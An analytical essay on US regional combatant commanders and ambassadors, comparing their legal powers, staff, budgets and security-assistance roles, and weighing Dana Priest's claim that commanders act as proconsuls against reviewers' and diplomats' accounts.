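# US Regional Military Commanders and the Growth of Their Diplomatic Influence

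## Regional commanders, ambassadors and the gap between their powers

The United States divides the world among a small group of four-star generals and admirals, each of whom commands all US forces in one region. They are formally called geographic combatant commanders, or regional commanders for short. Until October 2002, their title was "commander in chief". In most countries in these regions, the United States also has an ambassador, who runs the embassy and represents the president to the local government.

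Since the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 strengthened the commanders' position inside the military, observers have often called them proconsuls, after the Roman officials who governed provinces and commanded the troops there. They mean that the commander seems to have more influence abroad than the ambassador or the State Department. The reporter Dana Priest made a similar argument in her book *The Mission*. *Who Is the Real Chief of Mission?* (Arthur 2020), an Air Force officer's thesis on why the State and Defense Departments diverge, summarizes her as arguing that the decisions and relationships of commanders, not those of ambassadors, shaped US foreign relations.

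Legally, neither the commander nor the ambassador works for the other. Each has quite specific powers, which overlap less than one would expect from the Roman comparison.

### The regional commander

The Unified Command Plan, a presidential document, sets the combatant commands' missions and regional boundaries. National Review's *The U.S. Military Command Plan Needs a Reboot* lists six regions: Europe and Russia, the Middle East, the Indo-Pacific, Africa, South America and North America. Most of the other combatant commands are functional, meaning they cover a task, such as transport or nuclear forces, worldwide.

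The military's command map changes over time. In June 2026 the Defense Department restored Indo-Pacific Command's older name, Pacific Command (Simkins, 2026, *Fair winds, INDOPACOM*). In August *U.S. military quietly redraws command map in the Western Hemisphere* (Peralta, 2026) reported that the military was reshaping its commands across the Americas. The Independent has described a more drastic plan, which would put Central, European and Africa Commands under one new headquarters and the two commands for the Americas under another, cutting the total from 11 to eight. That cut had apparently not happened by the end of September 2026, because *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) counted the command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had just announced as the twelfth.

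Renaming a command or redrawing its borders does not change its commander's legal powers, which come from Congress. Under section 162 of Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code, command runs from the president to the secretary of defense, and from the secretary to the combatant commander, unless the president directs otherwise. This chain does not include the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's most senior officer, or the uniformed heads of the Army, Navy and other services. The president may send messages through the chairman, and the secretary may ask the chairman to oversee the commands, but neither arrangement lets the chairman command anyone. Ordinarily, therefore, only the president and the secretary of defense, both civilians, can give a regional commander orders.

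Congress drew that line in the Goldwater-Nichols Act. Arthur traces the law to a string of conspicuous military failures and to services that competed with each other for political advantage. Its stated aims included strengthening civilian authority in the Defense Department and giving each commander authority to match the job. It did this mainly by separating the people who use forces from the people who prepare them.

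The Army recruits, trains and equips the soldiers in an Army brigade. When the secretary of defense directs it, the secretary of the Army assigns the brigade to a combatant command, whose commander then decides how to use it. The Army continues to administer and support the brigade, but the Army's chief of staff does not command it in the field. Only the secretary of defense can authorize its transfer to a different commander.

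This separation makes regional commanders a useful test of the wider idea that whoever uses a powerful capability gains influence beyond the assigned job. If the idea is right, a regional commander should have more influence abroad than a service chief, who holds the same rank and whose service supplied the troops.

Over the forces they hold, commanders have wide powers. Section 164, also in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, lets a commander:

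- direct every aspect of military operations, joint training and logistics;
- set the chain of command within the command, and organize and employ its forces as the commander considers necessary for assigned missions;
- approve those parts of administration, support and discipline that the missions require;
- block appointments to the command's staff and to the commands directly below it, unless the secretary of defense waives the commander's consent;
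- suspend any officer assigned to the command, under procedures that the secretary sets.

A commander who considers this authority insufficient must promptly tell the secretary of defense, who is legally required to ensure that it is sufficient.

All of these powers apply only to American forces. Section 164 does not authorize a commander to negotiate with a foreign government, speak for the United States or instruct an embassy. The closest it comes to a foreign-policy role is the primary duty "to take actions, as necessary, to deter conflict". Arthur relies heavily on this phrase, arguing that it allows the Defense Department to act on its own interpretation of US security without consulting the State Department, or even the president.

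That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the section, under which the commander performs missions that the president has assigned or approved, subject to the secretary's authority, direction and control. The clause also cannot explain the standing of the commanders Priest wrote about, who served in the late 1990s and early 2000s, because Congress did not add the list of duties until December 2016.

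The commander's money also comes through the secretary. The annual defense budget must include a separate proposal for each command, which can cover joint exercises, force training, contingencies and selected operations, but the secretary decides what goes into it. The proposal may include the cost of special operations troops training with foreign forces, so the law does bring commanders into regular dealings with other countries' armies through a training budget.

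The president can also remove a commander. A December 2025 amendment, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Commanders of combatant commands*, left that power in place but requires a president who removes or transfers a commander early to notify Congress within five days and state the reason.

### The ambassador as chief of mission

The legal term for the head of an embassy, usually the ambassador, is chief of mission. When a post has no ambassador, a career diplomat acting as chargé d'affaires holds the same authority.

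Congress set out the chief of mission's job in the Foreign Service Act of 1980, in what is now section 3927 of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. The chief of mission has full responsibility for directing, coordinating and supervising all executive-branch employees in the country. In some embassies these employees come from about 40 departments and agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Diplomatic Missions* (2014). The section excludes correspondents of Voice of America, the government-funded broadcaster, because Congress wanted to protect their independence as journalists. It also excludes employees under the command of a "United States area military commander", an older term for a regional commander.

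Section 3927 requires any agency with staff in a country to keep the chief of mission fully and currently informed of what those staff are doing, and to make sure that they comply with the chief of mission's directives. The exception for staff under area military commanders applies only to the duty to comply, so an ambassador cannot order a regional commander's troops to stop what they are doing but has a right to know about it. Arthur reads the act as freeing the military from the duty to inform as well, and part of his case that Congress built disunity into foreign policy depends on that reading. The Congressional Research Service reads the exception as covering only compliance, and the wording supports that reading.

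Each new ambassador also receives a letter of instruction from the president. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department gives this letter more weight than the statute because it holds that an ambassador's authority derives from the president's constitutional powers in foreign affairs. The Foreign Service Journal (2007) dates the practice of sending these letters to John F. Kennedy. In *Defining lines of authority* (Armed Forces Journal, 2009), Charles Ray, a retired Army officer who became ambassador to Cambodia, dates it to Dwight Eisenhower. The underlying problem predates both presidencies. In 1952 Harry Truman had to order ambassadors to coordinate the agencies, including military advisory groups, that were distributing postwar security aid.

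A template of the letter in Barack Obama's name, which the State Department has hosted on its careers website, addresses the gap in the statute. It keeps the military exception, but the president instructs the ambassador and the area military commander to keep each other "currently and fully informed" and to cooperate on matters of mutual interest. Differences they cannot settle in the field go to the secretaries of state and defense. The ambassador may refuse other US officials entry to the country on official business, but the commander's personnel do not need that clearance.

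Many military personnel fall outside the exception. The Marines who guard the embassy, the defense attaché and the officers who run US military assistance programs in the country all work under the ambassador. Special operations troops usually come under the regional commander, but the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress requires the chief of mission's consent before they support foreign forces or groups that are helping US counterterrorism operations.

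Presidents have also split a single job between the two offices. In 2004 George W. Bush put the head of Central Command in charge of US efforts to organize, train and equip Iraq's security forces, with policy guidance from the chief of mission. Bush gave the secretary of state general direction of all assistance to Iraq.

Ray thought the exception was too vague. He argued that it is clear enough in full combat and in settled peace, but that few of the places where Americans serve are plainly in either state. He had faced the problem himself as acting head of the US consulate in Chiang Mai, Thailand. After a bar fight there, he refused to let the commander of a visiting force put uniformed American patrols on the city's streets. Ray said the troops were under civilian authority outside the exercise they had come for. The commander accepted this only after the ambassador intervened.

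In 1996 Ray was running the embassy in Freetown during an evacuation of Americans from neighboring Liberia. He vetoed a Marine air commander's plan for gunnery practice along the coast of Sierra Leone, which was then in a civil war. Ray prevailed in both disputes, but the accounts are his own, and the officers were in charge of an exercise and an air unit rather than a regional command.

### One commander and dozens of ambassadors

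On paper, the two offices look equal. The commander answers to the president through the secretary of defense, and under the Obama template the ambassador reports to the president through the secretary of state. They differ in how much of the world each covers.

General Thomas Waldhauser led Africa Command until his retirement in 2019. According to a National Defense University biography, his area of responsibility covered 53 nations. These were all the African states except Egypt, which belongs to Central Command. In principle that meant 53 chiefs of mission, though the real number can be lower because one ambassador sometimes covers several countries (the ambassador to Fiji has also covered Kiribati, Nauru, Tonga and Tuvalu). There are still dozens, and none has authority outside the countries to which the president has sent them.

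No diplomat had responsibility for as large an area as the commander. The closest was the assistant secretary of state for African affairs, who works in Washington and whose bureau covers 49 of the 53 countries in the commander's area. The other four, Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia and Libya, belong to the Bureau of Near Eastern Affairs.

Suppose the head of Africa Command wanted a single training program with Libya, Tunisia, Niger and Chad against arms smuggling across the Sahara. One staff would handle it, under one officer responsible for the whole military side. The State Department's side would involve four chiefs of mission and two regional bureaus, each with its own assistant secretary, and nobody below an under secretary of state is in charge of both bureaus. If only the ambassador in Niger objected and the dispute could not be settled locally, under the president's letter it would go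 to the secretaries of defense and state. The commander works directly for the secretary of defense, while the ambassador is one of a very large number who report to the secretary of state. The ambassador may not get much help. The Congressional Research Service quotes a former ambassador who warned that chiefs of mission cannot count on strong State Department support in a dispute with another agency.

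The assistant secretary could perhaps take up the ambassador's case, but as a colleague. Under the State Department's *Post Organization*, a chapter of the department's manual revised in April 2026, the secretary of state supervises chiefs of mission, while the assistant secretary for the region gives them "support". Arthur goes further and writes that assistant secretaries have no authority at all. That probably understates the authority of officials who spend their days drafting instructions to embassies, but he is right that they have nothing like a commander's power to deploy people and equipment.

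The mismatch in Africa is bad but not unusual. Using a 2009 map, Arthur found that the State and Defense departments drew roughly the same region only in Europe. Central Command's area in the Middle East and beyond was divided between two State Department bureaus, as was Pacific Command's. The ambassadors to India and Japan, for example, dealt with the same commander but different assistant secretaries.

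Vacant ambassadorships sharpen the contrast. In a December 2025 letter to President Trump, senators protested that his recall of nearly 30 career ambassadors would leave well over 100 posts vacant, about half of all US ambassadorships (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2025). An acting chief of mission has the full legal authority of the office but is only filling in, while a visiting regional commander is a four-star officer confirmed by the Senate.

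### Four claims inside one word

None of this settles whether regional commanders are proconsuls, partly because people use the word for at least four different claims:

1. Regional commanders have better access to foreign leaders than diplomats do.
2. They have more resources.
3. They prevail when they disagree with diplomats.
4. They escape civilian control.

The evidence on access is a record of who meets whom. In November 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, held talks with leaders of Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar in one week-long trip, according to *Глава ВС США обсудил военное взаимодействие с союзниками на Ближнем Востоке* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Few ambassadors could do the same, if only because an ambassador normally covers one country. The trip is weaker evidence that Cooper displaced any ambassador. Under the State Department's manual,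 official contact with foreign governments runs through the embassy "under ordinary conditions", and an embassy may well arrange a commander's meetings and send the ambassador along. Showing that Cooper had better access would require knowing how often the ambassador in Riyadh sees the same people, and who asked for the meeting.

Resources are the easiest difference between commanders and ambassadors to measure, but also the most easily misjudged. A command's budget pays for exercises, headquarters and preparation for war, most of which would be of no use to an embassy. A useful comparison counts only the staff, money and aircraft that each side can put into dealings with foreign governments.

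Determining whether commanders prevail over diplomats requires cases in which the two wanted different things, both positions are on record, and somebody decided between them. A policy that everyone favored from the start does not show who had more influence. The commanders' defeats must be counted as well as their victories, but defeats may be harder to find because an officer who gives way quietly leaves little for a reporter to write about.

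The claim that commanders have escaped civilian control is much stronger than the claim that they win arguments. It requires evidence that a commander disregarded an order or a law, or carried on a policy without the knowledge of the president and the secretary of defense. A commander who persuades the secretary to overrule an ambassador is still under civilian control, because a civilian made the decision, even if the State Department strongly opposed it.

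Commanders can therefore have real access and resources and still lose arguments with diplomats and follow civilian orders. For example, a commander might want to offer a Gulf ruler a bigger training program. If the ambassador objects and the secretaries of state and defense side with the ambassador, the commander delivers the smaller offer they approved. The commander may still arrive in a military aircraft with a large staff and go straight in to see the ruler, so someone who saw only the arrival would take the commander for a proconsul.

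## What reporters, commanders and diplomats described

The comparison with Roman proconsuls reached a wide public in September 2000, when Dana Priest, the Washington Post's Pentagon reporter, published a series of articles on the regional commanders. Her book *The Mission* followed in 2003. Concern about the military's role in diplomacy was older. The cover of The Foreign Service Journal's *Soldiers and Diplomats* (1998) carried the line "They Have to Work Together—Can They?" But by her account, Priest was the first reporter to watch the commanders at work abroad.

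### Aboard the commanders' aircraft

Priest found the subject by accident. In a television interview, C-SPAN's *The Mission* (2003), she recalled noticing, during an Army briefing on another topic, small special forces deployments she had never heard of. She later found special forces in 125 countries, including Pakistan, Colombia and Indonesia, where Congress had wanted to cut off relations. She kept asking what else the military was doing abroad, and many of the answers led her to the regional commanders.

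In 2000 she traveled with all four commanders of overseas regions, who then held the title "commander in chief", or CINC (pronounced "sink"). They were General Anthony Zinni of Central Command, General Wesley Clark of European Command, Admiral Dennis Blair of Pacific Command and General Charles Wilhelm of Southern Command. She spent months talking her way onto the trips and was the only reporter on any of them. The commanders had their own aircraft and took about 35 people along, including medics, aides and communications staff. Her longest trip, two weeks with Zinni, took her to Central Asia and Bahrain.

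Zinni became the book's main character. In a passage quoted in The American Prospect's review, he meets African kings, emirs, presidents and prime ministers, and chuckles that he has become a modern-day proconsul. James Fallows highlighted the camel rides and the falcon hunts with Saudi royalty in his review for the Washington Monthly. Zinni also used his old ties to Pakistani officers to deal with problems in US relations with the subcontinent, according to a review from the Hoover Institution (2003). He told Priest that many civilian officials would not want to give commanders political authority, but that the commanders already had it.

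Priest attributed the commanders' influence partly to the official peacetime role that the president and the secretary of defense had given the military, which they called "shaping" the environment. The commanders took this role seriously. They organized hundreds of exercises, sent officers to work with foreign armies and delivered disaster relief. Meanwhile, Congress was cutting the State Department's money, and the department had serious morale problems. US relations with the Persian Gulf states were largely military to begin with. Those states had bought $125 billion worth of American weapons since 1973, so the senior American officer for the region was the natural person to manage the relationship.

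*Taking the Lead*, Michael O'Hanlon's review essay on the book, quotes her central finding that under Clinton the military "came to surpass its civilian leaders in resources and influence around the world". She mainly criticized civilians in Congress, the White House and the State Department for failing to come up with anything better, and Pentagon leaders for not thinking hard enough about where they were sending troops. She did not accuse the officers of trying to seize power.

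*Standing Up to State and Congress* (Priest, 2000), a front-page article from the original series, opens with Blair landing in Jakarta on a visit that the US ambassador had opposed. That is closer to a real contest for influence than most of the scenes with Zinni, which show important people glad to see him. There is no reason to doubt those scenes, which Priest could observe directly, but she could not see from his aircraft who in Washington had decided what he would offer his hosts.

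Priest also depended on officers willing to have her along. Zinni believed that the public should know what the military was doing, and he was unusually frank. The Clinton administration had stopped him from speaking to the press after he told Congress that funding a small group to overthrow Saddam Hussein was a bad idea. Priest reached him just before he retired, and she told C-SPAN she thought he really wanted to share what his world had become. His successor, General Tommy Franks, commanded the war in Afghanistan in 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, but he seldom spoke to reporters and is almost absent from *The Mission*. The two men's relative prominence in the book mostly reflects how much each liked to talk.

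### Where the reviewers thought she overreached

Most reviewers admired the reporting but had doubts about the argument. Fallows called the book fascinating and important but thought it drew few conclusions of its own. He also said Priest "seems to forget" her plan to tell the story through the commanders. O'Hanlon counted about 135 pages on the Balkans alone, many of them about ordinary Army units.

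Those chapters support the claim that soldiers end up with civilian work when nobody else will do it, which is different from the claim about proconsuls. In the Kosovo town of Vitina, Priest watched American soldiers handcuff a mother in front of her children because the family would not leave a house that belonged to a Serb. The United Nations administration was responsible for evictions but kept avoiding them. The scene is good evidence for the first claim, but it has no bearing on whether a four-star general has more influence than an ambassador.

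The Hoover Institution reviewer wondered whether so much access had left Priest "blinded by the glint of four-star insignia", and pointed out that the headquarters budgets she found lavish were tiny by Pentagon standards. The American Prospect called her book "nonanalytic" and thought the pomp of the commanders' travels had gone to her head. Its better point, made almost in passing, was that the more active commanders in Priest's own anecdotes kept getting stuck in the politics of their regions and of Washington, which is evidence against her thesis.

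O'Hanlon, a scholar at the Brookings Institution, gave the most careful reply. He agreed that regional commanders had become powerful, and compared them to assistant secretaries of state posted abroad with their own aircraft, staff and spending money. But he disagreed about what their power meant.

O'Hanlon argued first that diplomacy was part of the commanders' new job. William Perry, Clinton's secretary of defense, and Ashton Carter, one of his assistant secretaries, had deliberately pushed the military into peacemaking in the Balkans and exchanges with the Chinese armed forces, and were proud of it. O'Hanlon also found little evidence that commanders had systematically overstepped their powers or pursued policies their civilian superiors opposed or did not know about. Clark went beyond administration policy most clearly, pressing for stronger options in the Kosovo war, up to a possible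 ground invasion, before the secretary of defense was ready. Clark's side largely won that debate, but the administration in effect fired him anyway. Finally, O'Hanlon thought the Bush administration had already reversed much of the trend, partly by taking away the commanders' old title.

The point about job descriptions is the strongest objection to the wider idea of influence beyond the assigned job. If a president tells a general to build relationships with foreign governments, and the general does, the resulting influence is part of the job. Priest could hardly object, since she herself traced the commanders' diplomacy to the official instruction to "shape" their regions. Defending the wider idea would require showing that the commanders' influence outgrew that instruction, and the book does not separate the influence they were told to build from any they gained beyond it.

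O'Hanlon conceded, though, that commanders occasionally used their power without Congress knowing, and that some of their money for training foreign forces escaped direct congressional oversight. His argument for civilian control is therefore only about control by the president and the secretary of defense. Priest was also complaining about Congress, and O'Hanlon partly conceded that point.

The political scientist Derek Reveron took up Priest's comparison in a collection he edited, *America's Viceroys*. Hansen (2007), in a review of the same title in the Naval War College's journal, traces the question to Priest's series and describes the book as a historical and contemporary analysis of the commanders' rising influence on foreign policy, so the collection treats that rise as real. Its title is a milder comparison than Priest's, since a viceroy rules in the name of a monarch who can recall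 him.

Howard Belote's essay "Proconsuls, Pretenders, or Professionals?" names three types of commander in its title. A pretender would be a commander who claimed political authority nobody had granted, while a professional would do political work because civilians had assigned it. O'Hanlon's evidence fits the professional best. Any of the three could have made Zinni's remark to Priest that commanders already had political authority.

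### Zinni's own explanation

In the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training's *General Anthony C. Zinni* (2008), a 2007 interview with a retired diplomat, Zinni explained why he spent so much time with foreign rulers. He said the NATO treaty keeps military relations in Europe going more or less by itself, but the Gulf had no such alliance, only separate arrangements between the United States and each country. Central Command owned no bases there and had no permanent forces of its own. Everything depended on personal relationships that somebody had to maintain, so he spent over 70 percent of his time in the region, although his headquarters was in Tampa, Florida.

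*Desert Fox*, the first chapter of the memoir the novelist Tom Clancy wrote with Zinni, describes what these relationships were for. In November 1997 Iraq threatened to shoot down an American U-2 aircraft that was supporting UN weapons inspectors. Zinni flew around the Gulf asking rulers to let the United States use their airspace, bases and waters for a retaliatory strike. They doubted that another limited bombing would achieve anything, but they agreed, and asked mainly that the extent of their help stay private. This was certainly diplomacy, but it was also a step in preparing a military operation, and it is hard to see how a commander in Zinni's position could have avoided it.

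Friendships formed this way could become politically important. Zinni told Congress in March 2000 that General Pervez Musharraf, who had seized power in Pakistan five months earlier, was "a personal friend of mine". At the same session, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Hearings on National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001* (2000), Blair said he had discussed Taiwan with military and some civilian leaders on a recent trip to China. These are striking activities for officers, but both men were reporting them to the body that controls their budgets. Blair added that his contacts with the Chinese military stayed within the limits Congress had set, and he called its reporting requirements reasonable.

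Zinni also believed in the work. Shortly before retiring, he told a Defense Department news service that peacekeeping and humanitarian operations were "the real missions" and that the military should stop resisting them (Kozaryn, 2000, *CENTCOM Chief Zinni Talks Issues, Bids Farewell*).

Zinni did not think he was pushing diplomats aside. He called relations with the ambassadors in his region "superb" and thought they would say the same. The New York Review of Books, in an admiring review of his memoir, described him as filling a void in diplomatic contacts, "with the local US ambassador always involved". It also said that the head of Central Command had become the most powerful American abroad by the 1990s. The two descriptions are compatible, but the first comes from Zinni's side, without the ambassadors' own accounts.

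Zinni's accounts of his failures are probably more reliable than his accounts of harmony, because they flatter him less. Soon after taking command, according to Clancy, he proposed to Defense Secretary William Cohen a six-point strategy for focusing less on Saddam Hussein and more on the rest of the region. Cohen listened politely, then told him to stay out of policy and stick to execution. The New York Review of Books reports almost the same words from October 1998, after Zinni had publicly mocked a plan to overthrow Saddam with the help of Iraqi exiles, so Cohen may have said it twice. The exiles' supporters in the Senate could not easily punish a serving general, so they blocked his political adviser, the diplomat Larry Pope, from becoming ambassador to Kuwait.

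Zinni had no more success with Iran. After the reformist Mohammad Khatami won the presidency there, Clinton asked whether the military could make some modest gesture. Zinni suggested joint search and rescue at sea and cooperation on oil spills. He recalled that Clinton liked the idea, but the administration never really adopted it.

Zinni's most painful example was the embassy in Nairobi. About six months before al-Qaeda bombed it in August 1998, he sent the secretary of state a personal message warning that the embassies in Kenya and Qatar were vulnerable to car bombs and offering help with a security assessment. Both ambassadors had come to him because Washington was not answering them. Zinni said the State Department told him to "butt out". The interviewer recalled that Prudence Bushnell, the ambassador in Nairobi, had publicly complained of the same neglect, which gives Zinni's account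 some support.

This episode is mixed evidence for Priest's argument. Two ambassadors evidently thought that a general might get a hearing where they could not, as Priest would have predicted. But when the general wrote directly to the secretary of state about the safety of American diplomats, he did not get a hearing either. He had more success after the bombing, in a dispute with his own colleagues. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to treat the embassy's protection as the State Department's responsibility, but he insisted on keeping a company of Marines there.

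Zinni's remark to Priest about political authority reads differently alongside these stories. He had access in the Gulf and Pakistan that many diplomats would have envied, but his superiors in Washington could ignore his advice on Iraq, Iran and embassy security, as they could any other official's.

### Commanders who wanted a stronger State Department

In public, at least, regional commanders have supported a strong State Department, which is not what one would expect if they were trying to replace diplomats. In early 2018 the heads of all six regional commands praised the department's work to Congress, and several warned against underfunding it. The U.S. Global Leadership Coalition, which campaigns for spending on diplomacy and development, collected their remarks in USGLC (2018). Admiral Harry Harris of Pacific Command said that "a weak State Department means you have to have a stronger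 Defense Department", and that he would much rather see both properly funded. General Curtis Scaparrotti of European Command said that his first objective in each country was to support the ambassador.

These quotations deserve some skepticism, because an advocacy group chose them and a general loses nothing by praising another agency. General Lori Robinson of Northern Command said that Defense Secretary James Mattis told his commanders every day that diplomacy leads, so they were partly repeating their boss. Admiral Kurt Tidd of Southern Command had a more direct interest, because the State Department's budget funded many of the programs he relied on to work with Latin American forces. His command carried out those programs but could not do so without the money.

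Even so, Harris's remark is close to Priest's own explanation. Harris and Priest both describe military influence as growing when diplomats lack the means to do their work, and neither explanation depends on a general's ambition.

A retired admiral described his own work with diplomats in The Foreign Service Journal (2025). From 2017 to 2020 he led US naval forces in Europe and Africa, a four-star post below the regional commands. He wrote that whenever he visited a country, he made it a priority to go first to the US embassy to see the ambassador or chargé d'affaires, and that he changed his schedule and talking points on the diplomats' advice where he could. When he could not travel, he invited ambassadors, defense attachés and the heads of allied and partner navies to conferences at his headquarters in Naples. His State Department political adviser coordinated the meetings.

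His account suggests that commanders do not always bypass ambassadors when dealing with foreign leaders. But he was writing in the diplomats' own magazine, in an essay that urged readers to protect them, and was unlikely to describe any quarrels with ambassadors there. His account also partly supports the opposing view. An officer who can gather the ambassadors of the Black Sea or the Balkans in one room with the region's naval chiefs has a power that none of those ambassadors has alone, though he may have used it courteously.

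### A diplomat who blamed the diplomats

Larry Butler, a former ambassador to Macedonia who later served as civilian deputy to the head of European Command, put much of the blame for the military's growing role in foreign policy on the State Department. In *Creeping Foreign Policy Militarization or Creeping State Department Irrelevance?*, he accepted that the military had more money, more people and a better regional structure. But he argued that the department had also taken on too many priorities after the Cold War and had not built lasting working relationships with the military.

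The evidence for too many priorities is the weaker half of the argument. Butler complained about more than 50 special envoys under Obama, and about a consulate in Indonesia that paid Los Angeles artists to paint murals at a school. These may have been poor uses of time, but he did not show that they gave any general more influence.

Butler's account of Iraq is more reliable because he was directly involved. In January 2007 he became the deputy assistant secretary of state responsible for the country, just as the State Department needed to staff 15 new teams to help rebuild Iraqi provinces. The department's office that should have helped said it was too busy, so the Defense Department had to lend the first 129 specialists from the National Guard and reserves. Butler recalled that the Pentagon "went ballistic" when the secretary of state told Congress about the arrangement. Defense officials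 were eager to hand this civilian work back, and at weekly meetings they berated him for not replacing their people fast enough.

Butler and Priest both saw the military filling a gap, but they disagreed about who had created it. Priest blamed Congress for underfunding the diplomats, a problem that more money would largely fix. Butler blamed the State Department itself. If he was right, the department would also have to send more of its people to work alongside the military and reward them for going. His career probably inclined him to that view, since he had spent three tours in a row advising military headquarters. He judged embassies partly by whether they attended European Command's events, though an ambassador who skipped one might have had a good reason.

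Butler's favorite example was Ryan Crocker, who became ambassador to Iraq in 2007, when General David Petraeus, not yet a regional commander, led the troops there. Petraeus had more than 150,000 troops, and Crocker had perhaps 2,000 people. Crocker told his staff to follow the military's lead, and did not mind when Petraeus called him his "wingman". In return, Butler wrote, Crocker gained enough standing to stop Petraeus's staff from setting up a rival to the embassy's economic assistance office. He also persuaded Petraeus that the embassy could do without a Defense Department task force that was trying to revive Iraq's state-owned factories. If Butler's account is right, the military's enormous advantage in people and money did not decide who ran economic policy. But the two men were unusually compatible, and Butler noted that their successors got on badly.

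Butler wanted to make such cooperation routine. One of his proposals was to let combatant commanders contribute to ambassadors' performance evaluations, so that ambassadors would have a reason to build relationships with them. That would be an odd way to regain influence from the military, because a regional commander would have a say in the careers of diplomats whom he has no legal authority to command.

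## Counting staff, money and programs

In a passage that the Hoover Institution reviewer quoted, Priest wrote that the commanders' headquarters had grown to more than twice their Cold War size in a decade when Congress cut money for diplomacy. Together the headquarters had $380 million a year, which she called lavish compared with the civilian agencies' resources.

That was only about a tenth of 1 percent of the defense budget, as the reviewer objected, but it could still seem enormous to embassy staff. Priest compared the headquarters with the civilian agencies, and on totals alone that comparison is also fairly weak. According to the Quincy Institute's *Responsible Statecraft Requires Remaking America’s Foreign Relations Tool Kit*, the US budget for international affairs was $23.5 billion in fiscal year 2000, about 60 times what the headquarters had. But that budget includes foreign aid,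 which an ambassador cannot spend on travel, staff or conferences, so it makes the diplomats look richer than they were.

Priest's claim that Congress had neglected diplomacy has better support. American Diplomacy's *The Case for Strengthening the Department of State* (2008) quotes a 1999 State Department report that described the department's overseas mission as "near a state of crisis". Two years later, a bipartisan national security commission called the department a "crippled institution" and said Congress had starved it of resources because of the department's inadequacies. The commission's finding partly supports both Priest, who blamed Congress, and Butler, who blamed the department.

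### What the headquarters counts include

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, provides better figures for the following decade. GAO's *Defense Headquarters* (2013) covers five of the six regional commands. Their authorized positions (military and civilian jobs the Defense Department had approved for funding) grew by about 50 percent between fiscal years 2001 and 2012, from roughly 6,800 to more than 10,100.

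GAO left out Central Command because of its part in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. That was sensible for an audit, but the comparison with proconsuls depends most on that command, which Zinni once led.

Most of the growth came from two new commands. Northern Command, established in 2003, defends the United States and supports civil authorities there, so its staff has little to do with influence abroad. Africa Command, established in 2008, fits Priest's argument better, because part of its purpose was to strengthen cooperation with African countries. But European Command had previously done most of that work, and about 420 of Africa Command's positions came from European Command. In the older commands, the growth was mainly in the headquarters that run special operations.

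Between 2004 and 2012, civilian positions at the five commands almost doubled, from about 2,370 to 4,450, while military positions fell by 9 percent. Defense officials told GAO that this was partly because they had been converting military and contractor jobs to civil service ones. The totals leave out contractors, so converting a contractor's job adds a position to the count without adding anyone to the headquarters.

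The functional commands, which have no region to look after, grew faster than the regional ones. They went from 5,731 positions in 2004 to 10,515 in 2013, a rise of 83 percent, according to GAO's *Defense Headquarters* (2014). The five regional commands grew by about 17 percent between 2004 and 2012. If regional headquarters were growing because their commanders were becoming diplomats, they should have grown faster than the functional ones. The comparison is imperfect because one functional command, Special Operations Command, also prepares troops who train foreign forces. But it suggests that military headquarters were growing for reasons that had little to do with diplomacy.

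Spending grew faster than staff. GAO found that the five regional commands' headquarters and mission costs, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $500 million in fiscal 2007 to $1.1 billion in fiscal 2012. These sums cover civilian pay, contractors, travel and equipment, but not military pay or the separate war budget. They cannot be compared directly with Priest's $380 million, which is in older dollars and may cover different costs.

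A rise in a command's total costs can be a poor measure of its diplomatic growth. Southern Command's costs more than quadrupled, from $45 million to $202 million. Its officials attributed the increase to earthquake relief in Haiti, a new headquarters building, and the transfer into its budget of existing costs for its special operations headquarters and the detention center at Guantanamo Bay. Of these, only the Haiti relief obviously involved helping a foreign government.

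The military services also run headquarters, called service component commands, to support each regional command. Those supporting the five commands had about 7,800 authorized positions in 2012, bringing the military total to about 17,900. By comparison, the entire US Foreign Service had about 17,000 members across six agencies in January 2025, according to the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' union.

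Comparing a command headquarters with a State Department regional bureau, its closest counterpart, would exaggerate the military's advantage, because a bureau is a Washington office that relies on separately staffed embassies for much of its work. Using the whole Foreign Service would understate the advantage, because it includes people who issue visas or inspect agricultural imports. Neither the Foreign Service total nor the military total is limited to people who deal with foreign governments. The military total includes people who plan operations, move supplies and run communications, and the component commands also organize and train forces for their own services.

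### How security assistance moved toward the Defense Department

Security assistance is better evidence of a commander's influence than staff numbers, because foreign governments receive it directly. A defense minister will certainly notice who can provide patrol boats, but may not care how many people work at a headquarters in Florida or Germany.

In the older arrangement, which still exists, the State Department manages security assistance under Title 22 of the U.S. Code. It decides which countries should receive help, and the military carries out much of the work. Admiral Tidd of Southern Command was referring to this kind of funding when he told Congress that his programs depended on the State Department's budget.

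In 2006 Congress gave the secretary of defense a separate power to train and equip foreign forces, under section 1206 of that year's defense authorization act. *Security Assistance Reform* (Serafino 2011) explains that the Defense Department could use this power to help foreign military and maritime security forces with counterterrorism, or to help them take part in or support operations alongside US forces. It began as a pilot program for urgent needs.

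Both embassies and regional commands could propose section 1206 projects. The Defense Department paid for them but needed the secretary of state's agreement. Commands and embassies were supposed to develop projects together before sending them to Washington, but they had done so in only five of the 14 cases that GAO auditors examined in 2007, according to GAO's *Building Partner Capacity* (2023).

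The sums were modest. Congress capped the program at $350 million a year, according to a 2014 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Security Assistance Reform*. By then it had cost about $2.2 billion, or roughly $245 million a year, and had supported programs in more than 40 countries. Projects for fiscal 2014 came to $314 million. Some helped ten European countries join the international force in Afghanistan, mainly to get more troops into a war the United States was already fighting, and others assisted five African countries.

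Former diplomats still thought the Defense Department had taken over too much. In a 2008 report, they urged Congress to transfer nearly $800 million a year in security assistance programs, including humanitarian aid, to the State Department, according to Common Dreams (2008). They argued that the secretary of state should choose the recipients and set the budget. They also thought the military was getting this work by default because it had the people and money, even though it lacked enough experience and knowledge.

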